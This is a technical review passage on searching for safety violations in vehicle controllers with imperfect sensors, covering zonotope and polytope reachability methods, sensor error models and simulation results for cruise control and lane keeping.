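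Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, handle this subtraction in the reverse problem, where the controller tries to reach a target and the disturbance opposes it. They first cover the set to be subtracted with a zonotope built from shortened copies of the larger set's own generators. Subtraction is then easy, because a generator whose copy has a fraction α of its length keeps a fraction 1 − α. They tested the method on two six-state aircraft models. An exact subtraction in the MPT3 toolbox and an approximate one in the CORA toolbox both stalled at the third backward step, while the new method continued past the thirty-ninth. The same subtraction could compute D, with the control set in place of the disturbance.

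Each step adds generators, so the list needs pruning. Yang and Ozay replace two generators with their sum or their difference. The merged generator has one factor θ where the original pair had two independent ones, so the new zonotope lies inside the old one. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) get significantly tighter results by updating their choice of pruning method as the calculation proceeds, taking into account how the set will change in the coming steps. Their method is meant for verification, which needs sets that enclose the true ones, so a tester looking for violations would need a version that produces sets inside the true ones.

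*Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) uses a more flexible shape, the constrained zonotope, whose factors θ must also satisfy linear equations. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope, including triangles, and that their sums and overlaps have exact formulas. To form an overlap, the computer keeps the factors of both sets and adds equations that require them to give the same point. According to *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025), lists of inequalities are convenient for overlaps but not for sums, lists of corners are convenient for neither, and constrained zonotopes are convenient for both.

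Subtracting sets remains difficult. Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024), in *Projection-Free Computation of Robust Controllable Sets with Constrained Zonotopes*, cite a proof that no method can always compute the exact difference in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They approximate the difference from the inside with a formula based on least squares, and compute 20 backward steps for a plant with 100 state variables in under 15 seconds. Like the aircraft calculation, this example solved a control problem and did not test an unknown controller.

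The step after a query uses only sums, matrix multiplications and an intersection, so constrained zonotopes would make it exact for large plants without scaling generators. Only D would still need an approximation. However, the set descriptions would still grow at every step, and the linear program for y would still need one copy per mode and corner.

All of these methods need a linear or affine plant. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) computes inner and outer approximations for conditions that mix "for every" with "there is". It applies them to a vehicle that steers at constant speed, whose motion is nonlinear. The inner approximations, which falsification needs, are usually harder to compute than the outer ones.

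### Choosing where to start and where to query

D is a stepped pyramid, which is not convex, so the implementation drops the union from the recursion and keeps each Dₖ as a separate polytope. It starts the search from the last nonempty Dₖ. In most of Yang and Ozay's examples, starting from the unsafe set gave comparable results.

The observation to query is the weighted average, described earlier, of the "closest" point and the "centre". The closest point is the qualifying observation whose compatible states come nearest to the initial set, and the centre is approximate. The average also qualifies because the qualifying set is convex.

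For X₀ = [9, 11] × [6, 9], the qualifying observations at horizontal position 10 have heights from 6.7 to 10.3, and the centre is (10, 8.5). If the tester aims directly for the initial set and queries at (10, 10.3), the compatible states have heights from 10.2 to 10.4. Only those at exactly 10.2 can reach X₀, and they need the full downward push of 0.2, so the remaining set is a line segment with no area. Averaging (10, 10.3) and the centre with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives (10, 9.58), and querying there keeps the whole rectangle [10, 11] × [9.48, 9.68]. The start is about 0.6 lower, but the next step has a set with nonzero area to work with. The weight of 0.6 is a tuning choice that Yang and Ozay used for all their continuous plants, and the theory does not determine its value.

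### Splitting the control set

In one of Yang and Ozay's examples, the controller uses only part of its permitted range, and the search does not reach the initial set unless the algorithm splits that range. The algorithm keeps a queue of pieces of the control set. It takes one piece, finds an observation that qualifies for the actions in that piece, and queries the controller with it. If the controller's action is in the piece, the search moves to the next backward step. Otherwise the algorithm splits the piece in two and returns both halves to the queue.

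Two misprints in the paper obscure this procedure. Algorithm 1 adds the new halves to the queue with an intersection sign (∩) instead of a union sign (∪). As printed, the first split would empty the queue, because the halves were not already in it. The definition of the qualifying observations for a piece uses the controller's output π(y) where it should use a general action u from that piece. With this misprint, the tester would have to know the controller's output in advance.

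Proposition 3 gives a condition under which splitting produces an observation to query. Suppose that for some observation y, the controller's action π(y) takes some compatible state into the interior of Xₖ under some disturbance, and that the plant's next state varies continuously with the action u. Then, if the pieces are small enough, at least one of them has a qualifying observation. This holds because slightly different actions from the same state, under the same disturbance, also lead into Xₖ, so every action in a small enough piece containing π(y) is dangerous.

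The proposition does not guarantee that the tester will query the observation it needs. For example, the earlier search with noise of 0.9 stopped at a set with x₁ between 10.55 and 10.625, where no observation qualified for the full steering range. If the range is split into a left half, from −1.2 to 0, and a right half, from 0 to 1.2, observed positions between 9.45 and 10.525 qualify for the right half, but the controller steers right only when the observed position is above 10. A query at the midpoint, 9.99, returns full left, which is outside the right half. Smaller pieces at the right-hand end only move the midpoint further left, and the observations that qualify for pieces at the left-hand end all make the controller steer right.

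A query at 10.2 would have worked. The controller would have returned full right, and the search would have kept the states between 9.3 and 9.625, a range more than four times as wide as the one where it stopped. Yang and Ozay suggest trying several observations per piece, which would find such cases, and going back to an earlier branch when one fails. Both require more computation.

### Model error as a third player

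So far the tester's model has been exact, but real plants have friction, air resistance and other effects that are awkward to include in set calculations. Yang and Ozay replace the detailed rule f with a simpler one that has two extra terms, p and q. They assign these terms to a neutral player, whose moves are determined by the physics and not chosen to help or oppose the tester.

The tester can calculate p before choosing the disturbance w, because p depends only on the state and the action. The term q also depends on the disturbance, or on something the tester knows only within bounds, so the tester must choose w without knowing q. In the crossing example, p is the part of the air resistance that grows with the square of the speed, and no q is needed. At 20 metres per second, this force is about 174 newtons, which slows a 1,462-kilogram car by roughly 0.02 metres per second in one 0.2-second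 time step (calculated from the published parameters).

Yang and Ozay illustrate the idea with a plant that has a single state variable:

detailed rule: x + u + w + log x + u² + u cos w
simple rule: x + u + w + p + q

Here p = log x + u² and q = u cos w. The paper gives no bounds on x, u or w. If x lies between 1 and 2, u between −0.5 and 0.5, and w between −0.2 and 0.2, then p lies between 0 and 0.943, and q between −0.5 and 0.5.

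Suppose the tester wants to force the next state into the target [2, 3.6], starting from x = 1.8, where the controller outputs u = 0.5. Since q can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the other terms must add up to between 2.5 and 3.1. The state and the action contribute 2.3. For any possible p, some permitted w brings the total into that range, so x = 1.8 belongs in the next backward set. In the actual run, p is log 1.8 + 0.25 = 0.838, and the tester chooses w = −0.1, for a total of 3.038. The actual value of q is 0.5 cos(−0.1) = 0.498, so the next state is 3.535, inside the target.

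A tester who had to choose w before knowing p could not guarantee this, because the possible values of p span 0.943 and the total must stay within a range 0.6 wide. For this plant, knowing p first lets the tester hit targets up to 0.4 narrower, which is the full range of the disturbance.

### Why the violation carries over

The simple model has to cover the detailed one in a particular order:

for every x and u, there is a p such that for every w, there is a q that makes the two rules agree.

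The search, in turn, keeps a state only if, under the controller's answer,

for every p, there is a w such that for every q, the simple rule leads into Xₖ.

The two statements fit together because wherever one has "for every", the other has "there is". The physics determines one particular p. The search condition holds for every p, so there is a suitable w for this one. With that w, the detailed plant moves exactly as the simple model does for some q. The search condition holds for every q, so the detailed plant also lands in Xₖ.

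The proof of Proposition 4 applies this argument at every backward step, as in the proof of Theorem 1, to show that the sets lie inside the true backward reachable sets of the detailed plant. A violation found with the simple model is therefore also a violation of the detailed one. The proof does not apply if the real plant departs from the simple model, even occasionally, by more than the bounds for p and q allow. Establishing these bounds for a real vehicle requires measurement.

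Generous bounds on model error can make the search miss a real crash. Suppose the swerving vehicle may drift sideways by up to 0.05 per step, a quarter of the permitted disturbance. Each step of D then trims 1.05 instead of 1, and the last non-empty rectangle narrows to [9.3, 10.7] × [6, 9]. With sensor noise of 1 and queries at the horizontal middle, the half-widths are 0.7, 0.325, 0.1375 and 0.044, after which no observation qualifies. The search stops at height 12, five short of the initial set, although it succeeded without the drift. The controller that switches at 10 would still crash, because the alternating sensor errors are just as effective with a small drift.

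### Adding a deadline

A controller can satisfy "do not crash" by stopping in front of the obstacle forever. Yang and Ozay therefore also test whether the vehicle always stays safe and reaches a target set within t_max steps. They add a clock z to the state, which starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. They then treat a missed deadline as a safety violation by counting any position outside the target with z ≥ t_max as unsafe.

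One backward search starts from the states that mean a crash, and another from those that mean a missed deadline. Each step of the second search keeps only positions outside the target. Otherwise, the search could return a run that reached the target in time and then left, which would satisfy the requirement.

The clock adds one dimension, so the polytope version can handle at most three other state variables. The clock goes down by 1 with each backward step and must reach 0 at the start of a run, so a search for a missed deadline needs at least t_max steps, and its sets must not become empty before then.

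## Which sensor errors can be represented, and which cannot

The search uses the sensor model for one purpose, which is to decide which states are compatible with an observation. So far that model has been very simple: a separate error at every step, within fixed limits. Real sensors also lose accuracy with distance, drop readings and overlook objects, and a camera delivers an image instead of a position. Some of these errors fit the search easily, some fit only with extra assumptions, and some do not fit at all. (Worked examples without a named source are illustrations, calculated from the numbers given with them.)

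### Fixed bounds, and errors that change slowly

Bounded additive noise follows the rule

y(t) = x(t) + v(t), with v(t) in a fixed set V.

V limits the size of each error but not the change from one error to the next. For the swerving vehicle, it therefore allows both a constant horizontal offset of 0.8 and an error that alternates between −1 and +1 at every step. Many sensors drift more slowly than that.

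This difference determines whether the controller that switches direction at 10 can crash. Suppose the horizontal error can change by at most 1 per step. When the controller steers left, the vehicle moves at least 1 to the left, so the observed position cannot rise. It therefore stays at 10 or below, and the controller keeps steering left. The same argument holds on the right. The vehicle passes the obstacle from every permitted start, whereas the search with fixed bounds produced a fifteen-step crash.

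A tester can model slow drift by adding the error b to the plant's state. The error then changes as b(t+1) = b(t) + a small disturbance, and the sensor reports x + b. Each drifting error adds a state variable, so the swerving vehicle would have four state variables, the most that the polytope version can handle.

### Bounds that depend on the state

The polytope version of Yang and Ozay also accepts noise limits that vary with the state, provided that they take the form

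Gₓx + Gᵥv ≤ g.

Two inequalities, v − 0.05d ≤ 0.1 and −v − 0.05d ≤ 0.1, describe a distance sensor whose error v is at most 0.1 metres plus 5% of the distance d. The error can reach 0.6 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 2.1 metres at 40 metres. Limits on the disturbance may take the same form. In the example of two cars at a crossing, they prevent the disturbance from pushing a car backwards. The zonotope version does not allow limits that vary in this way because it uses one fixed noise set.

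Because the inequalities are linear, the permitted pairs of state and noise form a convex set. The error limit can therefore be largest in the middle of the range and shrink towards the edges, but not the reverse. For a sensor whose error limit is smallest in the middle and grows towards both edges, a tester would have to use a tighter limit and miss some real violations, because a looser one could produce violations that the sensor cannot cause.

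A taxiing aircraft is an example of a peak in the middle. In *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information*, Yang and Ozay computed a steering rule that uses a camera under a small aircraft's belly to keep it within 1 metre of the taxiway's centreline. They assumed errors of at most 0.02 metres in position and 0.007 radians in heading, which held for most images from their flight simulator. The errors sometimes exceeded these limits close to the centreline, where the landing gear hid part of the painted strips. The aircraft had room to spare there, so it was unlikely to stray beyond 1 metre. A position-error limit such as |v| ≤ 0.05 − 0.03|x|, where x is the distance from the centreline in metres, would describe this pattern and satisfy the convexity condition.

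### Two cars that see themselves better than each other

At the crossing, each car measures its own motion more precisely than the other car's. The observation contains both views,

y = (x + v¹, x + v²),

where v¹ is the error in the first car's view and v² the error in the second car's. Each car knows its own position to within 0.25 metres and its own speed to within 0.25 metres per second. Its errors about the other car can reach 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second.

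Suppose the two cars are equally far from the crossing. The first car may estimate its own position as 0.25 metres too close and the other car's as 1 metre too far away, so it appears to be 1.25 metres ahead. The second car can make the same errors. If each car claimed priority whenever it appeared to be nearer by its own estimate, both could claim it whenever the true gap was less than 1.25 metres. With one shared estimate, the wrong car might go first, but only one car would claim priority. The model can represent conflicting estimates because it gives each car a separate error. For the search, the two controllers together still form one static controller.

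### Missing measurements

A sensor may also deliver nothing. Yang and Ozay, in *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements*, write

y(t) = x(t) if a(t) = 1, and y(t) = ∅ if a(t) = 0,

where ∅ marks a lost measurement. If any pattern of losses were possible, every measurement after the start could be missing, and the controller could never react to a disturbance. They therefore describe the permitted patterns with an automaton, a small machine that changes state with every 0 or 1 it reads and rejects sequences that break its rule. They require that the first measurement arrives, that a measurement may arrive at any step, and that the number of consecutive losses has an upper limit.

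One such rule is called (m, k)-firm. It allows at most k losses in any m consecutive steps:

a(t) + a(t+1) + … + a(t+m−1) ≥ m − k for every t.

A (4, 2)-firm rule allows the sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 but not 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, whose last four steps contain three losses. If the rule applied only to separate blocks of four steps, it would allow 1, 1, 0, 0 followed by 0, 0, 1, 1, which has four losses in a row.

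The controller has new information only when a measurement arrives. At that moment it doesn't know how long the next gap will be, so it has to plan enough actions for the longest gap still possible. For the (4, 2)-firm rule, this depends on the last three steps:

| Last three steps | Longest possible gap | Actions to plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
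| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

These four cases replace the seven that an automaton needs if it also tracks the moments when nothing arrives. Yang and Ozay combine the current case with the plant's state and solve the result as an ordinary safety game. Every measurement that arrives is exact, so the controller doesn't need older ones to determine the plant's state. Yang and Ozay prove that the method finds every state from which a controller can stay safe under the permitted losses.

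In one example, a car approaches a crossing and may lose the position of a pedestrian under the (4, 2)-firm rule. It can stay safe from the same states as a car with full information, because it can always stop without knowing where the pedestrian is. But the losses make it more cautious, and it tends to slow down even when the pedestrian has stopped walking, while a fully informed car would accelerate. In another example, the losses shrink the set of safe states when the disturbance is nine tenths as strong as the control and up to four of any seven measurements may be missing.

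This method builds controllers rather than searching for violations. A tester could add the automaton's state to the plant and treat ∅ as an observation compatible with every position. But a static controller must give the same action at every ∅, whereas a sensible controller follows the plan it made at the last measurement. Following that plan requires memory, so the query search cannot reliably test such a controller.

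Using the symbol ∅ also assumes that the controller knows a measurement is missing. A camera that fails to detect a car may instead report an empty road. In the general search, a tester can represent this error by making the observation "road clear" compatible with states where a car is ahead.

### Losing sight of one object

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, consider a car that always knows its own state but may lose track of another object:

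y = (own state, object's state) while tracking works
y = (own state, ∅) while it does not.

Laine and colleagues place no limit on how long the loss of tracking lasts, so the car has to plan as if it will never see the object again. The calculation first finds every state the object could reach by each later time. It then finds the situations from which the car has a manoeuvre that avoids all of those states, and they call this set of situations the eyes-closed safety kernel. The car may drive freely inside the kernel while tracking works, and it starts the evasive manoeuvre when tracking fails.

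In the paper's example, the car can travel at speeds of up to 4 and the other vehicle at up to 3. Five seconds after the last sighting, the other vehicle could be up to 15 units from where the car last saw it. The car can still escape from most situations because it is faster. The exceptions are when the two have already collided, or when the car is heading towards the other vehicle and cannot turn away in time.

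The guarantee requires the car to notice the loss immediately, and Laine and colleagues leave detecting it to other methods. The two vehicles must also move independently of each other. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

For a tester, situations outside the kernel play a role like D's. If tracking fails in one of them, no controller can guarantee safety, so a collision that follows is weak evidence against the controller under test.

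### Why a controller that remembers needs sets of states

A controller that makes full use of its memory tracks the set of all states that fit its observations and actions so far.

A single best estimate of a vehicle's position isn't enough to determine whether an action is safe. The best estimate may be 10 whether the vehicle could be anywhere between 8 and 12 or only between 9.9 and 10.1, yet an action that is safe for the narrow range may be dangerous for the wide one.

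Building a game on these sets soon becomes impractical, because the number of sets doubles with each additional state and a continuous plant has infinitely many states.

In the paper with the taxiing aircraft, Yang and Ozay avoid the construction by using only the latest measurement. They treat the measurement itself as the state of a new system, which moves as follows:

1. Take every state that could have produced the current measurement.
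2. Move all of them forward under one action and every possible disturbance.
3. Collect every measurement that the resulting states could produce.

They then look for a set of measurements where every measurement has an action that keeps all the collected measurements inside the set. This is a game with exact information, so standard methods can solve it.

The method of Yang and Ozay can require far more control than the task needs. Suppose a vehicle on a line has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step, its position changes by the control plus a disturbance of at most 0.2 in either direction, and the sensor errs by at most 0.3. With exact sensing, a control of 0.2 can cancel the disturbance. With this sensor, the method needs a control of 0.8 and finds no safe set with anything weaker. A reading of 1.3 could come from any position between 1 and 1.6, and the method requires one action that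 brings all of these back to 1 or below whatever the disturbance, even though a vehicle that has stayed safe can't be beyond 1.

Steering by 0.2 is still enough with the noisy sensor. The controller can steer left by 0.2 when the reading is positive and right by 0.2 otherwise. It steers the wrong way only within 0.3 of the centre, where one step in the wrong direction does no harm. Yang and Ozay report a six-state example in which the full construction finds three safe starting states and their method finds none.

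When the method finds a safe set, some controller could have kept the system safe with the same sensor from any start inside that set. A start outside D doesn't guarantee this. A violation that begins in the safe set is therefore a fault of the controller and not of the sensor alone. In 2020, Yang and Ozay named generating test cases from these sets as future work.

### Cameras: shifting the state

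A camera makes the set calculations impractical for two reasons. Even the low-resolution images in the camera experiment of Yang and Ozay contain 3,072 numbers each, and it is hard to write down a formula for how a camera turns a state into pixels. They therefore treat the camera and the controller as a single block, which takes in a state and returns an action. The sensor error is now a shift s of the state at which the camera takes the image:

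y = x + s.

To query the block at y, the tester places the simulated vehicle at y, takes an image there and records the controller's action. In the resulting scenario, the vehicle is at x but receives the image from x + s. The observation y has only as many numbers as the state, so the search can proceed as before.

Proposition 5 connects these shifts to noise in the image itself. Let c(x) be the image that the camera takes at state x. Suppose that the model permits any change to this image of size at most e, and that images change by at most L per unit of state:

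‖c(x′) − c(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

A function with this property is called Lipschitz. If the shift s is no larger than e/L, then

‖c(x + s) − c(x)‖ ≤ L‖s‖ ≤ L × e/L = e.

Adding permitted noise to the true image can therefore produce the shifted image exactly. With e = 0.5 and L = 10, this holds for all shifts of up to 0.05. Any violation the search finds with such shifts is also a violation under the permitted image noise.

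The converse is false, because many image errors match no shift. A dead pixel, a raindrop on the lens or a sticker on the vehicle ahead changes the image in a way that moving the camera would not. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and e limits the usual Euclidean distance, a noise of 0.5 could change one of the 3,072 numbers by 0.5 or all of them by about 0.009. A search over shifts tries only a small part of these possibilities. (The printed proof treats the images that some state could produce within distance e as equal to all images within that distance. The former are only a subset of the latter, but the proof needs no more than that.)

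The proposition can also be stricter than necessary, because the same L has to hold everywhere. If images change at a rate of 10 beside an obstacle and 2 far from it, the proposition allows shifts of only 0.05 everywhere, even though shifts of up to 0.25 would be acceptable far from the obstacle.

A more serious problem is that L may not exist. When a car emerges from behind a truck, a tiny movement of the camera can change the image abruptly, and no finite L can bound such a jump. Yang and Ozay concede that real cameras are rarely Lipschitz, but note that other analyses of camera-based controllers also assume they are. Without that assumption, the search can still find violations caused by shifted images, but nothing guarantees that image noise of a given size could cause them.

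### A possible error sequence may be very unlikely

A scenario within the bounds can be extremely unlikely, as the swerving vehicle illustrates. Suppose that it starts at (10.3, 17) with no disturbance, and that the horizontal errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The vehicle turns left at 10.3 only if the error is −0.3 or lower, which has a probability of 35%, and turns back at 9.1 only if the error is above 0.9, which has a probability of 5%. Eight such steps, alternating between the two, cause the violation by bringing the vehicle into D, and their combined probability is about one in 11 million.

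Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, start from probabilities instead of bounds. Their sensor rule is

y(t) = C(i)x(t) + D(i)ω(t),

where ω is Gaussian noise and i switches at random between 1, when the car detects the vehicle ahead, and 0, when it misses it. In their cruise-control example, x contains the error in the following distance and the difference in speed. During a miss, C(0) removes the distance from the measurement and D(0) increases the noise.

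The switching follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of a switch depends only on the current value of i. In the milder setting, misses begin at a rate of 0.5 per second and end at a rate of 4 per second, so an average miss lasts a quarter of a second and the car misses the vehicle ahead about 11% of the time. In the harsher setting, misses begin at a rate of 3 per second, and the car misses the vehicle ahead about 43% of the time. In simulations of the harsher setting, Yan and colleagues' controller kept the following distance stable, while three comparison controllers failed and collisions occurred.

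The theorem guarantees that the average squared tracking error eventually stays below a fixed limit. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because the average can stay low even if a few runs end in a collision. The theorem assumes known error rates and leaves out constant bias. The controller uses different settings during a miss, so misses must also be detected as they happen.

A worst-case search can use this model only if the tester chooses cut-offs. Without them, the Gaussian noise would have no upper limit, so every state would be compatible with every observation, and a miss could last for ever. In the milder setting, for instance, a one-second cut-off would exclude about 1.8% of misses, and a two-second cut-off about 0.03%.

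### Setting bounds from data

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, choose such a cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound from recorded errors without assuming a particular distribution. Their controller relies on an estimator, and they bound the estimator's error as follows:

1. Record M runs, with both the true state and the estimate at each sampling time.
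2. Note the largest error in each run.
3. Sort these M values and take the k-th smallest as the bound, where k is (M + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The error in a new run then stays within the bound at every sampling time with probability at least 1 − α. Jahanshahi and Chen used 500 runs and α = 0.05, so k is 476. If the new run is interchangeable with the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 476 is just over 95%.

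For a simulated vehicle with noisy position readings and no speed sensor, the bound was 0.0742. Jahanshahi and Chen added a small allowance for error growth between samples, enlarged the obstacles accordingly and computed a controller. If their assumptions about the estimator hold, the true state stays safe over the five-second horizon with probability at least 95%. In simulation, it stayed safe more often than that.

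The bound depends on the new run being like the recorded ones, so a change of weather or controller can invalidate it. The recordings must also include the true state, which may require a test track or a simulator. The 95% is an average over runs, so a sensor could exceed the bound every time the sun is low and still stay within it in 95% of runs overall. A finite bound at 95% requires at least 19 recorded runs, and one that fails at most once in a million runs requires at least 999,999.

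Jahanshahi and Chen use the bound to design a controller, where an overestimate somewhat reduces performance but not safety. An overestimate is more harmful in testing, because the search may report a violation that the real sensor could never cause. Even an accurate bound limits only the size of the errors, not their order. The search chooses the order deliberately, so it may find a sequence within the bound that the sensor would practically never produce.

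## Simulations with exact sensing: cruise control and lane keeping

In 2018, Chou and colleagues avoided these problems by leaving out sensor noise, so every controller they tested received the exact state. They asked whether an invariant set, computed from a vehicle's equations of motion, could supply good test cases for controllers designed by other methods. They considered a test case good if its initial state and disturbance led to a violation that another controller could provably have avoided. They expected to find such cases on the boundary of the invariant set, where few safe actions remain.

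### Two driving tasks

An adaptive cruise controller holds a set speed on an open road and keeps a safe distance behind a slower car. The model's three state variables are the car's speed v, the gap h to the lead car, and the lead car's speed v_L.

1462 dv/dt = F − 51 − 1.2567v − 0.4342v²
dh/dt = v_L − v
dv_L/dt = a

The car weighs 1,462 kilograms. The controller chooses the force F, within comfort limits that allow braking at about 2.9 m/s². The disturbance is the lead car's acceleration a, which ranges from −0.97 to 0.65 m/s². The car must keep a gap of at least 4 metres and a time gap (the gap divided by its own speed) of at least 1.7 seconds. The full requirement also limits force and speed.

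In the lane-keeping task, the car travels at 20 m/s and the disturbance is the road's curvature. The state consists of the car's distance from the lane centre, sideways speed, heading error and rate of turn. The car must stay within 0.9 metres of the centre, which keeps a 2-metre-wide car inside a 3.8-metre lane. The full requirement also limits the other three variables, mostly for comfort, so the car can violate it without leaving the lane.

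### Starting on the boundary

Each invariant set is a union of polytopes. To find points on its boundary, Chou and colleagues lay a grid over all the state variables except the last. Each grid point defines a line along which only the last variable changes. They compute where this line enters and leaves each polytope and discard any of these points that lie inside another polytope.

For cruise control, the last variable is the lead car's speed. Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 34 metres, exactly the minimum of 1.7 seconds. Full comfortable braking shrinks the required gap by about 5 metres every second (2.945 × 1.7). The car can therefore keep the rule only if it is closing on the lead car at 5 m/s or less, so the boundary lies at a lead-car speed of about 15 m/s. (This calculation ignores air and rolling resistance.)

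The interior starts are the boundary starts moved inwards, which for cruise control usually means a larger gap and a faster lead car. Both sets of starts lie in the invariant set, so every violation from them is controller-specific.

### Choosing the disturbance

Inside D, the solution of the dual game gives a disturbance for every step. The tester has to apply it, because a run that starts in D may still end safely if the disturbance is chosen carelessly. But the tests start outside D, where the solution doesn't specify a disturbance, so Chou and colleagues add a rule for driving the state towards danger.

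The smallest ellipsoid that contains the safe set gives each state a level, which is lowest at the centre and rises outwards. At each step, the tester picks the disturbance that leads to the highest level. If lateral position were the only state variable in lane keeping, the level would be (y/0.9)², where y is the distance from the lane centre. Given a choice between road curvatures that would put the car at 0.40 or 0.55 metres, the tester would pick the one that leads to 0.55 metres, because the level there is 0.37 rather than 0.20.

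Raising the level is a heuristic, and it can push the vehicle away from the unsafe set if that set is an obstacle in the middle of the safe set, as for the swerving vehicle. The ellipsoid also doesn't exist if the safe set is unbounded, as in cruise control, where the gap has no upper limit. For such cases, the paper suggests minimising the distance to D directly or using a very elongated ellipsoid.

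The study also tried simpler disturbances. In cruise control, the lead car held its speed, braked as hard as its limits allowed, or gradually settled at 20 m/s. In lane keeping, the road was either straight or switched between its sharpest bends depending on which way the car was drifting.

All of these tests run forward from the start, and the controller receives a normal sequence of states. It can therefore have memory, unlike the controllers in the later query-based search.

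### The cruise-control results

The nine cruise controllers are of three types. A proportional controller applies a force in proportion to the difference between the car's speed and a target speed. A proportional-integral controller also reacts to the sum of past differences. The model predictive controllers have planning horizons of 0.2, 0.8 or 2 seconds. The tenth entry is the open-source driving software of the self-driving start-up Comma AI.

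The table gives the percentage of tests that broke the full requirement, first from interior and then from boundary starts.

| Controller | Lead car holds its speed | Dual game | Lead car brakes fully | Lead car settles at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 600 | 41 / 43 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 29 / 41 |
| Proportional, gain 1,800 | 25 / 26 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 19 / 24 |
| Proportional, gain 4,000 | 17 / 16 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 12 / 12 |
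| Proportional-integral, gains 600 and 200 | 60 / 63 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 58 / 67 |
| Proportional-integral, gains 1,800 and 400 | 49 / 42 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 48 |
| Proportional-integral, gains 4,000 and 2,000 | 42 / 31 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 45 / 36 |
| Predictive, 0.2 s | 19 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 13 / 20 |
| Predictive, 0.8 s | 15 / 14 | 20 / 15 | 25 / 23 | 12 / 11 |
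| Predictive, 2 s | 15 / 14 | 20 / 15 | 25 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Comma AI | 15 / 44 | 29 / 48 | 29 / 48 | 43 / 56 |

Tests could count toward a rate of 100 percent without ending in a crash. Under the dual game, the proportional controller with a gain of 4,000 crashed in 9 percent of interior tests and broke the time-gap rule in 21 percent. In the other 79 percent, its only violation was coming closer than 4 metres to the lead car. It must have been travelling at less than 2.4 m/s when it did so, because a higher speed at that distance would also have broken the time-gap rule.

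This happens because the controller's target speed is the smaller of 20 m/s and h/ω, where ω is the desired time gap. Behind a stopped car, this target stays above zero as long as any gap remains. The controlled car keeps creeping forward because nothing in the formula makes it stop at 4 metres.

The gain k determines whether the creeping ends in a collision. With the lead car stopped, the equations become

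dh/dt = −v
dv/dt = −((k + 1.2567)/1462) v + (k/(1462ω)) h.

If (k + 1.2567)² is less than 4 × 1462k/ω, the solution oscillates around h = 0, so the gap reaches zero while the car is still moving. For any desired time gap between 1.7 and 3.2 seconds, this happens with gains of 600 and 1,800 but not with 4,000. The published crash rates agree with this calculation. When the lead car braked fully, the two lower gains led to a crash in every test, while the highest gain led to a crash in 15 percent of interior tests and 13 percent of boundary tests.

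The three predictive controllers use the same kind of target speed, and the constraints printed in the paper require only that the gap stay non-negative. By that description, all three should creep too close. Only the one with the shortest horizon did so in every test, and Chou and colleagues do not explain why the other two did better.

Comma AI's software never caused a crash in the cruise-control tests. When the lead car held its speed, the software's violations were mostly of the time gap. When the lead car braked fully, the software also let the distance fall below 4 metres, the desired minimum in its own code, in 29 percent of interior and 43 percent of boundary tests.

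Full braking by the lead car was a more damaging disturbance than the dual game. Every controller crashed at least as often under full braking, and the crash rate of the lowest-gain proportional controller rose from 62 to 100 percent of interior tests. For a task this simple, an obvious disturbance such as full braking is a better test than the computed one.

### Why interior starts often failed more

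Under the dual game, interior starts commonly failed more often than boundary starts, though Chou and colleagues had expected the reverse. The proportional-integral controller with the highest gains, for example, crashed in 30 percent of interior tests and 21 percent of boundary tests.

They attribute this to the braking lead car. As long as it brakes, the gap shrinks and the state moves towards the boundary, wherever the run began. An interior start can even make the situation harder, because the controller first accelerates towards 20 m/s when the gap is larger. By the time the gap has closed, the car is moving fast and has few safe actions left. If the lead car speeds up to 20 m/s instead, the gap eventually grows, so violations occur early in the run or not at all, and boundary starts should fail more often.

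The published rates support the second part of this explanation only weakly. When the lead car settled at 20 m/s, four of the nine controllers failed more often from the boundary, four more often from the interior, and one equally often from both. The four that failed more often from the boundary also did so when the lead car held its speed. They are the two lower-gain proportional controllers, the lowest-gain proportional-integral controller and the predictive controller with the shortest horizon. The choice of controller therefore seems to matter at least as much as the lead car's behaviour.

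Some of these differences are only one percentage point, and the paper does not give the number of starts. (One lane-keeping rate of 0.2 percent implies more than 400 starts in that test, but the cruise-control tests may have used a different number.)

The hypothesis held much better in lane keeping. Each of the nine controllers failed at least as often from the boundary as from the interior on every road. On curved roads, the predictive controller with the longest horizon broke the full requirement in 11 percent of interior tests and 44 percent of boundary tests, though it left the lane in at most about 1 percent of either.

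No predictive controller failed on a straight road, but the one with the shortest horizon left the lane in every test on curved roads. Neither way of choosing the curves caused more failures for every controller. One proportional-integral controller left the lane in every test when the road followed the car's drift, but in only 38 percent of interior and 63 percent of boundary tests when the curves came from the ellipsoid rule and the dual game. Another ended outside the lane in at most 1 percent of tests with the drift rule and in 5 to 10 percent with the computed curves.

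### Comparison with a black-box tool

S-TaLiRo is a black-box falsification tool that uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next starting state and disturbance. Chou and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of seven cruise controllers, with at most 100 simulations per run. They used its default search method, simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

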